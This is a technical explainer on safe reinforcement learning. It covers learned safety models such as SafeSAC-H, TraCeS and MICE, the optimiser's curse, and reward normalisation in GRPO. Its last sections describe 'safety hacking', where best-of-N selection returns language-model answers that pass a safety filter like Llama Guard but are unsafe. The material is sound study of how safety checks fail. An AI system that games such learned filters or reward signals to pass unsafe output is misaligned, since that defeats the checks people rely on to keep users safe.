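At each step, the network outputs the log-probability that the step is safe. The sum of these is the log-probability that the whole run is safe, and training compares this sum with the label. A run looks safe only if every step's log-probability is near zero, so one very negative value is enough to make it look unsafe.

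The policy-training method, SafeSAC-H, chooses actions to maximise:

Q_R + λ × Q_ψ − α × log π.

Here Q_R is the expected future reward and Q_ψ is the expected future sum of safety scores. The last term encourages the policy π to keep trying varied actions. The derivation produces this objective without λ, which Low and Kumar point out assumes that Q_R and Q_ψ are similar in size. They add λ because the two values can differ greatly in size in practice.

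The safety term can be very small compared with the reward. A run with a predicted 99% chance of being safe has a log-probability of safety of −0.01, and a run with a predicted 99.9% chance of being *unsafe* has one of about −6.9. Returns on simulated running tasks are often in the thousands, so at λ = 1 near-certain danger would lower the total score by less than 1% of the return. For the delivery robot, a predicted 0.15 chance of an accident gives a safety term of log 0.85, or −0.16. The shortcut's total score would then be 15.84 at λ = 1, and λ would have to reach about 37 before the corridor scored higher. With the true accident probability of 0.4, the safety term is log 0.6, or −0.51, and λ would have to reach about 12.

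A penalty based on the logarithm of the probability of safety has an advantage over one based on the accident probability, which can never exceed 1. The logarithm falls without limit as the probability of safety approaches zero, so the penalty can be very large when the model is very confident that an action is unsafe. Reward outweighs the penalty mostly when the risk is moderate or the model's prediction is uncertain.

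SafeSAC-H adapts λ during training. The designer chooses d, the proportion of runs that should be safe, and the method raises λ when the average score per step is below (log d)/n, where n is the number of steps in a run. With d at 0.9 and 1,000 steps, the target is about −0.0001 per step. Averaging makes the shortfall a thousand times smaller than over the whole run, so updates to λ need a larger step size for it to rise quickly enough.

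Low and Kumar trained the safety model on about 400,000 runs from an agent that pursued only reward, and the model classified 97–99% of runs correctly. They used the real safety rule, rather than the model's predictions, to evaluate policies. SafeSAC-H reached its target of 90% safe runs on seven simulated robot tasks. An agent without the safety term earned more reward on these tasks but quickly became unsafe.

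A variant that differed only in how it adjusted λ missed the target on all seven. It compared the average probability of a safe run with d, without taking logarithms. Low and Kumar conclude that it set λ too low, so reward dominated. This is probably partly because the shortfall in a probability can never exceed d, here 0.9, however unsafe the runs are, while the shortfall in a log-probability can keep growing. Both variants used the same safety model, so a good model evidently isn't enough if λ stays too low.

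### A cost and a budget that shift together

SafeSAC-H needs no budget in units of cost, because the designer specifies a proportion of safe runs. A more obvious approach is to learn a cost for each step, learn the budget too, and predict whether a run is safe from the difference:

probability of safety = σ(learned budget − total learned cost),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Low and colleagues built this model as a point of comparison for their own method. They observe that if training adds the same constant to the budget and to every run's total cost, no prediction changes. A budget of 25 with a total cost of 30 gives the same answer as a budget of 125 with a total cost of 130, so the labels cannot show which pair is right.

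They suggest that this may explain some of the model's erratic results. But the shift is harmless if the policy's constraint compares the same two quantities, since a policy that is 5 over the budget before the shift is still 5 over it afterwards. It does harm when the policy's training treats the cost and the budget differently. Low and colleagues write the constraint with discounted costs, which give later steps less weight. Suppose the extra 100 is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, at 0.1 per step. With their discount factor of 0.99, it adds only about 10 to the discounted cost but still adds 100 to the budget, so the policy gains about 90 units of slack that have no basis in the labels.

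It is doubtful that this happened in the experiments. The main tests labelled each run at regular intervals as well as at the end, and an evenly spread shift would change the predictions for shorter stretches. The comparison model also had no memory of earlier steps, which alone could explain poor results.

### How TraCeS assigns blame

TraCeS avoids learning a separate budget by working with probabilities throughout. It assumes that a violation cannot be undone, so a run that has become unsafe stays unsafe. The paper's summary for general readers gives crashing, entering a forbidden area and exceeding a total safety budget as examples. The method doesn't suit rules whose violations an agent can later correct, such as keeping a room's average temperature within a range over a day.

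After each action, TraCeS first estimates the probability that the run has not yet broken the rule. Suppose the estimates after four actions are 0.98, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.29. TraCeS then divides each estimate by the one before it, and the first by 1. This gives the factors 0.98, 0.99, 0.31 and 0.97, whose product is the final probability, 0.29. The third action has by far the lowest factor, so it receives most of the blame.

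In practice, the network first produces the factors, all between 0 and 1, and then multiplies them to get the probability for the run so far. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the labels. An action that occurs about equally often in safe and unsafe runs tends to get a factor near 1, because its presence barely helps predict the label.

The second step takes the negative logarithm of each factor to get a cost. In the example, the costs are about 0.02, 0.01, 1.17 and 0.03, and they add up to 1.24, which is −log 0.29. This turns the product into a sum, so an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can use the costs directly.

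The third step is to set a budget. The designer again chooses d, the proportion of runs that should be acceptable, and wants the average of p to be at least d, where p is the estimated probability that a run is acceptable. Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

log E[p] ≥ E[log p].

If E[log p] is at least log d, then E[p] is at least d. TraCeS therefore limits the average total cost to a budget of −log d, which is about 0.105 when d is 0.9.

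This substitute constraint is stricter than the original. Suppose 95% of a policy's runs have p = 1 and the remaining 5% have p = 0.001. The average p is 0.95, which is above 0.9, but the average cost is 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35, more than three times the budget. The policy would have to reduce the bad runs to about 1.5% of the total. Low and colleagues prove a limit on how much stricter the substitute can be, but they describe it as a worst-case diagnostic, and it is very loose for long runs.

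The strictness helps only if the estimates are accurate. The delivery robot's budget of 0.2 accidents per trip corresponds to d = 0.8, or a TraCeS budget of 0.223. If the network gave every shortcut trip a 0.85 probability of being acceptable, the estimated cost would be 0.163, which is below the budget, so the shortcut would appear to be allowed. TraCeS also uses the estimated costs to update λ, so λ would fall to zero as before.

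The method guards against lasting errors mainly by continuing to collect labels while the policy trains. The network predicts both a typical value and a spread for each cost, and TraCeS sends the runs with the largest spread relative to their total cost for labelling. Low and colleagues compared this with random selection, allowing each method 1,000 labelled runs and using a true budget of 25. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the average cost was 18.0 with TraCeS's selection and 31.1 with random selection. On most of the 12 tasks, though, both methods kept within the budget, and random selection sometimes had the lower cost.

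TraCeS is worse at distinguishing severe violations from mild ones. Once a run has almost certainly broken the rule, further harm cannot change its label, so later actions tend to get factors near 1. In a task with a budget of 25 unsafe steps, the estimated cost typically peaks around when the total crosses 25. The labels do little to train the network to rate a run with 300 unsafe steps as worse than one with 30.

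### What better blame achieved

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on the 12 tasks without revealing the cost or the budget of 25 to the agent. They compared it with the cost-and-budget model and with PPO-Lagrangian, an adaptive-multiplier method that had access to the true costs. On eight tasks they also tested RLSF, a 2024 method by Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri that learns costs from labelled runs but is told the budget. The figures for four simulated robots are averages over eight training runs:

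| | True costs: return / cost | RLSF: return / cost | Cost-and-budget model: return / cost | TraCeS: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 3,097 / 20.3 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,624 / 99.7 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,620 / 284.2 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,491 / 16.7 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

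The cost-and-budget model exceeded the budget on 7 of the 12 tasks. TraCeS stayed within the budget on all 12 and used fewer labelled runs on 10 of them.

The difference is largest on Hopper, where the cost-and-budget model incurred almost 17 times the cost of TraCeS for practically the same return. By the break-even condition, a penalty of (1,620 − 1,611)/(284.2 − 17.1), or less than 0.04 per unit of true cost, would have made the TraCeS policy the better one. Such a small gain in return could outweigh only a very weak penalty, so the learned signal must have given almost no useful guidance in some of the training runs. The cost varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 289, that the average describes few of them well.

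The HalfCheetah results look more like a trade-off, since the cost-and-budget model got about 250 more reward than TraCeS but also incurred 77 more cost. On Walker2d, the cost-and-budget model had higher reward and lower cost than TraCeS.

PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget on five tasks despite having the true costs. It limits only the average cost to 25, whereas TraCeS aims to keep 90% of runs within 25. The stricter target usually lowers the average cost and often the return, so these results don't mean that learned costs are more accurate than true ones.

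RLSF was usually cautious, with costs below 6 on five of its eight tasks, but it exceeded the budget on one, with a cost of 33.8. Because it knows the budget, it avoids the problem of a cost and a budget that shift together. Its caution reduced its return on Ant, but on Walker2d it achieved the highest return in the table with almost zero cost, using more than twice as many labelled runs as TraCeS.

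On the robots in the table, each labelled run had a label every 20 steps, or 50 labels in 1,000 steps, rather than one for the whole run. If the label at step 20 is safe and the one at step 40 is unsafe, the violation must have happened in between, which makes credit assignment far easier. In a separate test, Low and colleagues gave TraCeS 5,000 runs with a single label at the end of each, and it met the budget on two of four tasks. On HalfCheetah, the average cost rose to 50.8 and the return fell to 1,530, even though TraCeS had nearly twice as many labelled runs as before. But coarser labels didn't always hurt. With 1,000 labelled runs on Ant, TraCeS did slightly better on both measures with a label every 100 steps than with one every 20.

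Wrong labels also weakened the signal. Low and colleagues randomly reversed some labels and describe the method as robust when up to 10% are wrong, tending to become more cautious as noise increases. On Hopper, though, the average cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9 with 5% of labels wrong, and to 49.0 with 20% wrong. The results on AntRun, another task, fit their description better. With 20% of labels wrong, the return fell from 494 to 310 and the cost stayed close to the budget.

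A small test with a human reviewer gave a similar ranking of the three methods that learn from labels. For each of three training runs, the reviewer labelled 100 HalfCheetah runs by whether the robot fell over. The trained robot stayed upright in 67% of test runs with TraCeS, 50% with RLSF and 33% with the cost-and-budget model. With so few training runs, the order could easily have been different.

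### When normalisation cancels the penalty

Even an accurate and heavily weighted safety penalty can lose its influence when the training algorithm rescales rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first developed for mathematical reasoning in language models, samples a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer.

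In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to a driving system, comparing groups of possible trajectories for the same traffic scene. Their reward is a weighted sum of scores for qualities such as comfort, progress and keeping to the speed limit, but it drops to zero if the car collides or leaves the road. After initial training on human driving, nearly 80% of groups contained no safety violation. They argue that dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards makes small differences in comfort within these groups count as much as the difference between a collision and a safe drive in other groups.

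Normalising rewards within a group can give a small difference in smoothness a larger total effect on the advantages than a collision. In one group of eight trajectories, seven are safe, with rewards of 0.90, and one collides and gets 0. After normalisation, the safe ones have advantages of +0.38 and the collision has −2.65. In a second group, all eight are safe, but four get 0.90 and four get 0.92 because the ride is slightly smoother. Their advantages are −1 and +1. The absolute advantages add up to about 5.3 in the first group and 8 in the second. If training subtracted the average without dividing by the standard deviation, the totals would be about 1.6 and 0.08.

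A larger penalty would not help. If the collision had a reward of −1,000 instead of 0, the standard deviation would grow in proportion, and the advantages would still be +0.38 and −2.65. Likewise, when a collision is the only difference within a group, raising the penalty multiplier λ by any amount would not change how strongly training on that group discourages the collision.

Tang and colleagues replaced the group's standard deviation with a fixed constant, which preserves differences in scale between groups. Ordinary GRPO raised the car's progress score from 91.6 to 94.1 out of 100 but lowered its collision-avoidance score from 94.8 to 93.9. With the fixed constant, collision avoidance rose to 97.3 and progress was 91.9. The change also cut the share of groups with a safety violation from 6.7% to 4.7%.

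The results fit the argument, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the balance between groups. Removing the standard deviation also changes the overall size of the training updates relative to a separate term that keeps the car close to human driving. Testing a version of GRPO with its updates rescaled to the same average size would separate the two effects. Repeated training runs would also be useful, because the drop in collision avoidance is only about one point and could be due to chance.

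Normalisation never reverses a preference within a group, and the colliding trajectory in the example still receives the strongest push of all 16. Harm therefore arises only if what the car learns from the many safe scenes, such as driving a little faster, makes collisions more likely in the rare dangerous ones. The safe groups must also vary in reward, because eight identical rewards produce no advantage and so no competing signal. Normalising over a whole batch of scenes instead of each group separately would largely avoid the problem.

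The fixed constant doesn't help in the most dangerous scenes. If all eight trajectories collide, every reward and every difference from the average is zero, so the car learns nothing from that scene.

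## Why optimisation favours underestimated danger

So far, moderately bad luck has led the delivery robot's safety model to underestimate the danger of one shortcut. If the robot has several shortcuts to choose from, the model will almost certainly underestimate the danger of at least one. Suppose there are ten, each with a return of 16 and a true accident probability of 0.4. The model's estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15. With λ at 20, the robot leaves the corridor if any shortcut's estimate is below the break-even value of 0.3.

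Each shortcut has about a 25% chance of getting an estimate below 0.3, but the chance that at least one of the ten gets one is about 95%. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 0.17, and a shortcut with that estimate appears to score about 12.6, compared with 10 for the corridor.

Raising the multiplier gives less protection with ten shortcuts than with one. Doubling λ to 40 lowers the break-even value to 0.15. A single shortcut then has a 5% chance of looking good enough, but the chance that at least one of ten does is still 39%.

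### The minimum of noisy estimates

Write C_i for the true cost of option i and ε_i for the error in its estimate, which averages zero. Then:

E[min(C_i + ε_i)] ≤ min C_i.

On average, the lowest of the noisy cost estimates is at most the lowest true cost. The lowest estimate can never exceed the estimate for the safest option, which equals that option's true cost on average, and it is lower whenever another option has a lower estimate. This holds even if the errors are not independent or normally distributed, although their dependence and distribution affect the size of the bias. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the inequality to cost critics and credit it to a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz.

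The robot weighs reward as well as cost, but if the returns are known exactly, a similar argument works for the penalised score. The chosen option has an estimated score at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true score no higher. Its score is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best option's score, whose error averages zero. Since the returns are exact, the overestimate must come from underestimating the cost. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the general version of this proof in three lines.

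### The optimiser's curse

The name "optimizer's curse" comes from decision theory. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers analysts who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will on average turn out worse than predicted. In the same way, an option chosen for its low estimated cost will on average have a higher cost than predicted.

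The average disappointment grows with the number of options. In Smith and Winkler's examples, which Ben-Haim reproduces, all options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The average disappointment is then 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. The robot's 0.17 comes from the ten-option figure (0.4 − 1.54 × 0.15). *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, quotes a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for thirty options, so the lowest of thirty shortcut estimates would average about 0.1. A neural network policy has far more than thirty actions, but similar actions tend to have similar errors, so the effective number of options is smaller than the number of actions.

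The average disappointment is largest when the options are equally good. If their true values differ, the choice depends less on estimation error, so the disappointment is smaller. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) shows that this reduction is smaller than they first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. If three shortcuts had accident probabilities of 0.25, 0.4 and 0.55, each estimated with a standard deviation of 0.15, the estimate for the one that looked safest would be about 0.08 too low on average, compared with 0.13 if all three were equally dangerous.

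Shared errors also reduce the bias. If a faulty camera shifts all ten estimates by the same amount, choosing the lowest adds no further error. The chance that any estimate falls below 0.3 returns to 25%, but when one does, all ten shortcuts look acceptable.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge using Bayes' rule. Suppose experience with similar alleys suggests that accident probabilities vary around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate then gets a weight of 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.15²), or 0.31, so an estimate of 0.17 rises to 0.33. The shortcuts stay in the same order because their estimates are equally noisy, but the robot now prefers the corridor. Ben-Haim questions where the prior comes from. Designers who expected an average of 0.1 instead of 0.4 would lower the 0.17 estimate to 0.12.

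### How the error spreads

A cost critic learns partly from its own predictions, so an underestimate in one state can lower the estimates for the states that lead to it. When a simple learning agent is trying to reduce cost, the training target for an action is:

cost just incurred + γ × lowest estimated cost among the next actions,

where γ is the discount factor. The target takes a minimum over noisy estimates, so it is too low on average even if the cost just incurred is exactly right.

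Suppose the robot's route crosses three squares in a row, and at each square it must take one of ten alleys, each with a true expected cost of 0.4. Ignoring discounting, the route's true cost is 1.2. If the errors are independent, the critic's estimate at the last square averages 0.17. Each earlier square adds another 0.17, so the estimate at the first square averages about 0.51. The street leading to the first square then looks fairly safe, even if the critic has made no error about the street itself.

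Ordinary fitting errors add up too. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows that a reward critic's estimate equals the expected discounted sum of future rewards minus future errors. The same algebra applies to costs. If each estimate falls short of its target by 0.01 on average and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the total shortfall is 0.01/(1 − 0.99), or 1.

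Many agents choose from a continuous range of actions and never compute a minimum. Training instead nudges the policy in whichever direction the critic rates as better. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this also makes reward estimates too high, and Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, adapted the proof to costs. Let π̂ be the policy after a small update that reduces the estimated cost Ĉ, and π the policy after a similar update that reduces the true cost C. Then:

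Ĉ(π̂) ≤ Ĉ(π) ≤ C(π) ≤ C(π̂).

The outer inequalities hold because, for small enough steps, each update does at least as well as the other on the measure it optimises. The middle one is the assumption that the critic does not already overestimate the cost of π. An unbiased critic satisfies this assumption, but one designed to err towards high cost estimates may not.

Underestimates of danger also spread more readily than overestimates. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that a policy avoids actions that look bad, so the values of those actions rarely affect later updates. An action that looks safer than it is gets chosen more often, so its estimate influences more of the other estimates. However, an agent that keeps learning will discover the accidents that such an action causes, whereas it may never discover that an avoided action was safe. How much bias remains in practice therefore has to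 be measured.

### Are errors in cost worse than errors in reward?

A reward estimate can be useful if it only ranks the actions correctly, but costs have to stay within a fixed budget. Wu and colleagues add that near the budget, even a slight error in the estimated cost can distort the penalty weight λ. If the policy stays the same, the best value of λ for the penalised objective is infinite when the estimated cost is slightly over budget and zero when it is slightly under.

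Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) go further in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, saying that a reward critic does not suffer from approximation errors if it preserves the relative priority of actions. That is too strong when reward competes with cost. Suppose the robot's reward critic estimates the shortcut's return at 20 instead of 16 and correctly estimates the corridor's at 10. The ranking by reward is still correct, but the break-even accident probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The robot would then take the shortcut even if it knew the true accident probability of 0.4. An adaptive multiplier could compensate, but λ would have to exceed 25 rather than 15.

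The asymmetry can also disappear. With a fixed λ, subtracting the same amount from every route's estimated cost doesn't change which route the agent chooses, because the agent never compares the cost with a budget. An underestimate that makes a safe action look even safer may also do no harm.

Random noise can change how both the reward critic and the cost critic rank actions. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, note that the penalised objective favours overestimated returns as well as underestimated costs, and the same action can benefit from both errors. The remaining asymmetry is mainly in the consequences, since underestimating cost can cause accidents, while overestimating it usually wastes reward.

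### Measuring the gap

Researchers measure the bias by comparing a critic's prediction with the cost the current policy actually incurs. Wu and colleagues did this for SAC-Lag, which combines a standard learning algorithm with an adaptive multiplier. They used 100 test runs to approximate each true value. On two example tasks, SAC-Lag severely underestimated cost and often exceeded the budget. SAC-Lag is off-policy, meaning it reuses data from earlier versions of the policy, and such data may be a poor guide to what the current policy will encounter.

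Gao and colleagues found that two on-policy methods, which train on runs by the current policy, also underestimated cost consistently and substantially in several environments during training. They took the true cost to be the average discounted cost over 1,000 runs. The first method, CPO, dates from 2017 and keeps each policy update small enough to predict its effect on cost. The second, PID Lagrangian, was developed by Stooke and colleagues and adjusts λ based partly on the size of the current violation and how fast cost is changing.

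Averaging over 1,000 runs makes it unlikely that the gap is just noise in the measured costs, but it doesn't show that selection among noisy estimates caused the gap. A critic will also underestimate cost if its predictions start near zero and training hasn't yet corrected them, or if they lag behind a policy that is becoming more dangerous. Varying the number of available actions while keeping the critic's noise the same would help to separate these explanations.

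### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), stores states in which the policy from the previous round of training incurred a cost, and raises the estimated cost near them. To save computation, it compresses each state with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between states.

For each new state, MICE finds the 10 nearest states in the memory. A stored state at distance l contributes a similarity of:

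0.001 / (l² + 0.001).

To get the added cost, MICE takes the square root of the sum of these similarities and then normalises it. Before normalisation, the added cost is 3.16 for a state identical to all ten neighbours, 0.95 for a state at a distance of 0.1 from all of them, and 0.1 for a state at a distance of 1. A near repeat of an accident therefore gets a high cost even if the critic's own prediction for that state is too low.

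The method multiplies the added cost by a weight β and includes it in the critic's training target. β rises if the critic's last estimate was below the actual costs from recent runs, and falls if it was above them. A further factor shrinks β towards zero as training continues, and Gao and colleagues use this to prove that the estimates converge to the correct values. The proof covers finite problems with a lookup table instead of a neural network, and requires the agent to try every action, including dangerous ones, in every state infinitely often.

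They also prove a limit on the cost of the policy after each update:

C ≤ d − I + √(2φ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)².

Here d is the budget, I is the expected total added cost, φ limits how far one update can move the policy, and ε is the largest average change in expected cost, in any state, from switching to the new policy's actions. The limit is lower than CPO's by I. But with the experimental settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 × ε, so an ε of 0.1 would allow a cost of about d + 140 − I. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than this guarantee is.

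The main tests covered eight simulated tasks with a budget of 25. In four, a robot had to reach a goal among hazards or circle an area without crossing its boundaries, and in the other four it had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Gao and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps, with six runs per task. They built MICE on both CPO and PID Lagrangian and compared both versions with several other methods, including Saute and Simmer, which add the remaining budget to the agent's observations.

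On the four running tasks, MICE never exceeded the budget during training, and it learned at least about as fast as the other methods. It matched Saute and Simmer on safety and earned more reward. On the navigation tasks, it reduced violations while earning similar or higher returns. PID Lagrangian earned more than MICE on HalfCheetah, and CPO earned more on one car navigation task, but each exceeded the budget on that task. Gao and colleagues plot returns and costs as curves without giving final figures, so it is hard to say how large the improvements were.

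The gap between estimated and true cost also moved towards zero. A simpler correction, which trains two cost critics and uses the higher estimate, reduced the gap on two navigation tasks but did not remove it. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the two critics making similar errors.

MICE does more than make the agent more cautious everywhere. When Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, returns fell, and there were more violations with 5 than with 3. A constant raises the estimates but does not distinguish dangerous states from safe ones. Gao and colleagues also tested budgets of 0, 15 and 25 on one navigation task and report that MICE adapted to each.

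### Dangers the agent has never met

A memory of accidents doesn't help the robot avoid dangers unlike any recorded in it. If the robot has an accident on one of its ten shortcuts, MICE raises the estimated cost of similar states but adds almost nothing to the estimate for a shortcut that looks very different. On average, 2.5 of the ten estimates are below 0.3, so the robot may have to learn the true costs of two or three shortcuts through accidents before it returns to the corridor.

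The warning helps only if distance in the compressed sensor readings reflects danger. If two alleys look alike but only one is dangerous, the warning keeps the robot out of the safe one too. States that are dangerous for the same reason, such as ice on the ground, may also be far apart in the robot's sensor readings.

Another weakness is that the memory holds only unsafe states from the previous round of training. A hazard that the policy has avoided for a while therefore seems likely to drop out, even though Gao and colleagues say the memory helps to stop agents from forgetting hazards and revisiting them later.

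In the experiments, the simulator also reported costs without error. For noisier settings, Gao and colleagues suggest storing states whose expected future cost exceeds a threshold. But if the cost critic makes that estimate, the states whose danger it underestimates most may never enter the memory. They also suggest building the memory from existing records when accidents are too expensive, which helps with hazards that other agents have already met.

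### When more data helps

The optimiser's curse shrinks in proportion to the noise. With nine times as much data, the standard deviation of the robot's estimates would fall from 0.15 to 0.05. The lowest of the ten estimates would then average about 0.32, close to the true 0.4 and just above the break-even value. There would still be about a 21% chance that at least one shortcut's estimate fell below 0.3.

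This assumes that the extra data concern the shortcuts and that the model can represent the truth. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model's average error on past data is arbitrarily small. For the option that looks best, the model predicts an outcome comparable to the best achievable, but the real outcome is zero. This happens even when past decisions were random and the analyst checks the result on separate data. The model is accurate where most of the data lie, but optimisation selects a decision for which it is inaccurate.

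On-policy training helps because when an underestimate leads the robot to take a shortcut, the next batch of data includes the accidents that happen there. Li and colleagues note that most safe reinforcement learning methods are on-policy, partly because off-policy methods have struggled to stay within the cost budget. But Gao and colleagues found substantial underestimation in the on-policy methods CPO and PID Lagrangian, so fresh data evidently did not remove the bias fast enough. Some off-policy methods compensate by penalising uncertain cost estimates.

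Fresh data also become less informative about danger as the policy becomes safer. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the "safety paradox" in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a safer policy has a higher upper bound on the relative error of estimates based on the number of steps until the first violation. This doesn't mean that the error itself must grow or that the estimate will be too low, but the delivery robot shows why the error might grow. If the robot takes a particular shortcut on 1% of its trips, a thousand trips provide only ten trials of that shortcut, and the estimate from those trials has a standard error of about 0.15.

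## Filtering with a safety model, then choosing the highest reward

A large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty, but a hard filter prevents this. The system discards every option its safety model rejects, whatever the reward, and then chooses the remaining option with the highest reward. Suppose the delivery robot discards every route whose estimated accident probability is above its budget of 0.2. A shortcut with an estimate of 0.25 is then unavailable even if its reward is 1,000.

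But the filter stops only the dangers that the safety model detects. The original shortcut still passes with its estimate of 0.15, and at least one of the ten equally dangerous shortcuts in the earlier example would pass about 62% of the time. Among the actions that pass, the agent chooses by reward alone, so it would take a shortcut with an estimate of 0.19 over one with an estimate of 0.01 for a slightly higher reward.

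Language-model systems often draft several answers to a prompt, discard those that a safety model rejects, and rank the rest with a reward model. Wachi and colleagues call this constrained best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of drafts. If the safety model rejects every draft, the system gives no answer.

A softer approach skips the filter and ranks drafts by reward minus λ times a learned cost. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) set λ using a small sample of prompts. In their theory, the average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the budget. For one Llama model, this λ was 0.6. Learned reward and cost models rated the answers as far less harmful at 0.6 than at 0, but GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings were similar at 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues point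 out that GPT's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were strongly correlated, so they may not measure the two separately. The penalty may also have improved the learned scores more than it improved safety.

### Contamination and amplification

Wachi and colleagues define safety hacking as selecting an output that passes the learned safety test but breaks the true safety rule. The term doesn't imply an attempt to deceive the filter, since every output is an ordinary sample from the model. They distinguish contamination, which is unsafe output that passes the filter, from amplification, which is the extra chance of selecting that output because the reward model ranks it highly.

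Their simplest example has only two possible answers to a prompt. Suppose the model gives a safe answer 99% of the time and an unsafe one 1% of the time. Both pass the filter, and the reward model scores the unsafe answer slightly higher. The system then returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears among the drafts. If ε is the probability that a single draft is unsafe, the chance of safety hacking is:

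1 − (1 − ε)^N.

With ε at 0.01, the chance that choosing the highest-reward draft returns the unsafe answer is 1% for one accepted draft, about 63% for 100 and about 99% for 500. The contamination rate stays at 1%, so picking an accepted draft at random would return the unsafe answer 1% of the time at any N.

This problem can occur even when both models are accurate on average. The reward model's error can be tiny, because only the order of the two scores matters. The filter is badly wrong about the unsafe answer, but that answer is rare, so the filter's average error can also be small. With an acceptance threshold of 0.95, its root-mean-square error can be as low as 0.95 × √ε, or 0.095 when ε is 0.01. If ε were 0.0001, the error could be about 0.01, and 46,000 drafts would still make hacking 99% likely.

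If the reward model scored the safe answer higher, extra drafts would make the system safer, because it would return the unsafe answer only if all N drafts were unsafe. The probability of that is ε^N, which is one in 10,000 for two drafts when ε is 0.01.

### Why the highest scores decide the outcome

Real models have many possible answers, and some safe ones score above some unsafe ones. To handle this, Wachi and colleagues pick a reward level t. Let a be the probability that a single draft is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let u be the same probability for an unsafe draft. If no accepted safe draft scores above t and at least one accepted unsafe draft does, the system must return an unsafe answer. The chance of hacking is therefore at least:

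(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − u)^N.

If at least one accepted safe draft scores above t and no accepted unsafe draft does, the system must return a safe answer. The upper bound on the chance of hacking is therefore one minus the probability that this condition holds.

Both bounds hold at every reward level, so one can choose the level that gives the tightest bound. If a is 0.001 and u is 0.01 at some level, the lower bound is 57% for 100 drafts. At the same level, it is only 37% for 1,000 drafts, because a safe draft will probably score above that level too. A higher level may then give a better bound.

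Hacking becomes certain as N grows, provided that the reward level can keep being raised so that the expected number of safe drafts above it, N × a, shrinks towards zero while the expected number of unsafe drafts above it, N × u, grows without limit. The highest scores must therefore come from unsafe answers, even if these are a tiny minority of the accepted answers.

Errors in the reward model can produce this pattern. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of n errors grows roughly in proportion to their standard deviation times √(log n). If true rewards stay within a fixed range and the reward model is noisier on accepted unsafe answers than on accepted safe ones, the unsafe answers get the highest score as n grows. This resembles selection among noisy cost estimates, except that the noise is in the reward and determines which of the filter's mistakes the system returns.

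The theorem applies to each prompt separately. If the condition holds for 5% of prompts, the hacking rate over all prompts must eventually reach about 5%, but it needn't go higher.

Wachi and colleagues illustrated the result with a toy simulation. Each draft had a 39% chance of being safe and accepted, a 1% chance of being unsafe but accepted, and a 60% chance of being rejected. Among accepted drafts, the true reward was 0.8 for safe ones and 0.2 for unsafe ones. The learned reward was the true reward plus random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe drafts and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

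The hacking rate rose from 0.023 with one draft to 0.9996 with 8,192 drafts, and the average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. With 8,192 drafts, the filter accepts about 3,200 safe drafts, whose highest score averages about 1.5. It accepts only about 80 unsafe drafts, but their highest score averages about 2.6.

When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups, the hacking rate fell to zero by 32 drafts. When the standard deviation was 0.6 for the unsafe group, the rate reached 0.697 at 8,192 drafts. So a large number of drafts doesn't cause hacking by itself. The simulation confirms the mathematics, but it can't show whether real reward models make this kind of error.

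### The language-model experiment

Wachi and colleagues used prompts from three public collections of harmful requests, 714 for testing and 179 for calibration. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, wrote 256 answers to each prompt. The filter, Llama Guard 3, accepted an answer if it estimated the probability of safety at 0.95 or more. A reward model called Beaver ranked the accepted answers. Nobody had checked the answers by hand, so the researchers used another model, the HarmBench classifier, in place of the true safety rule.

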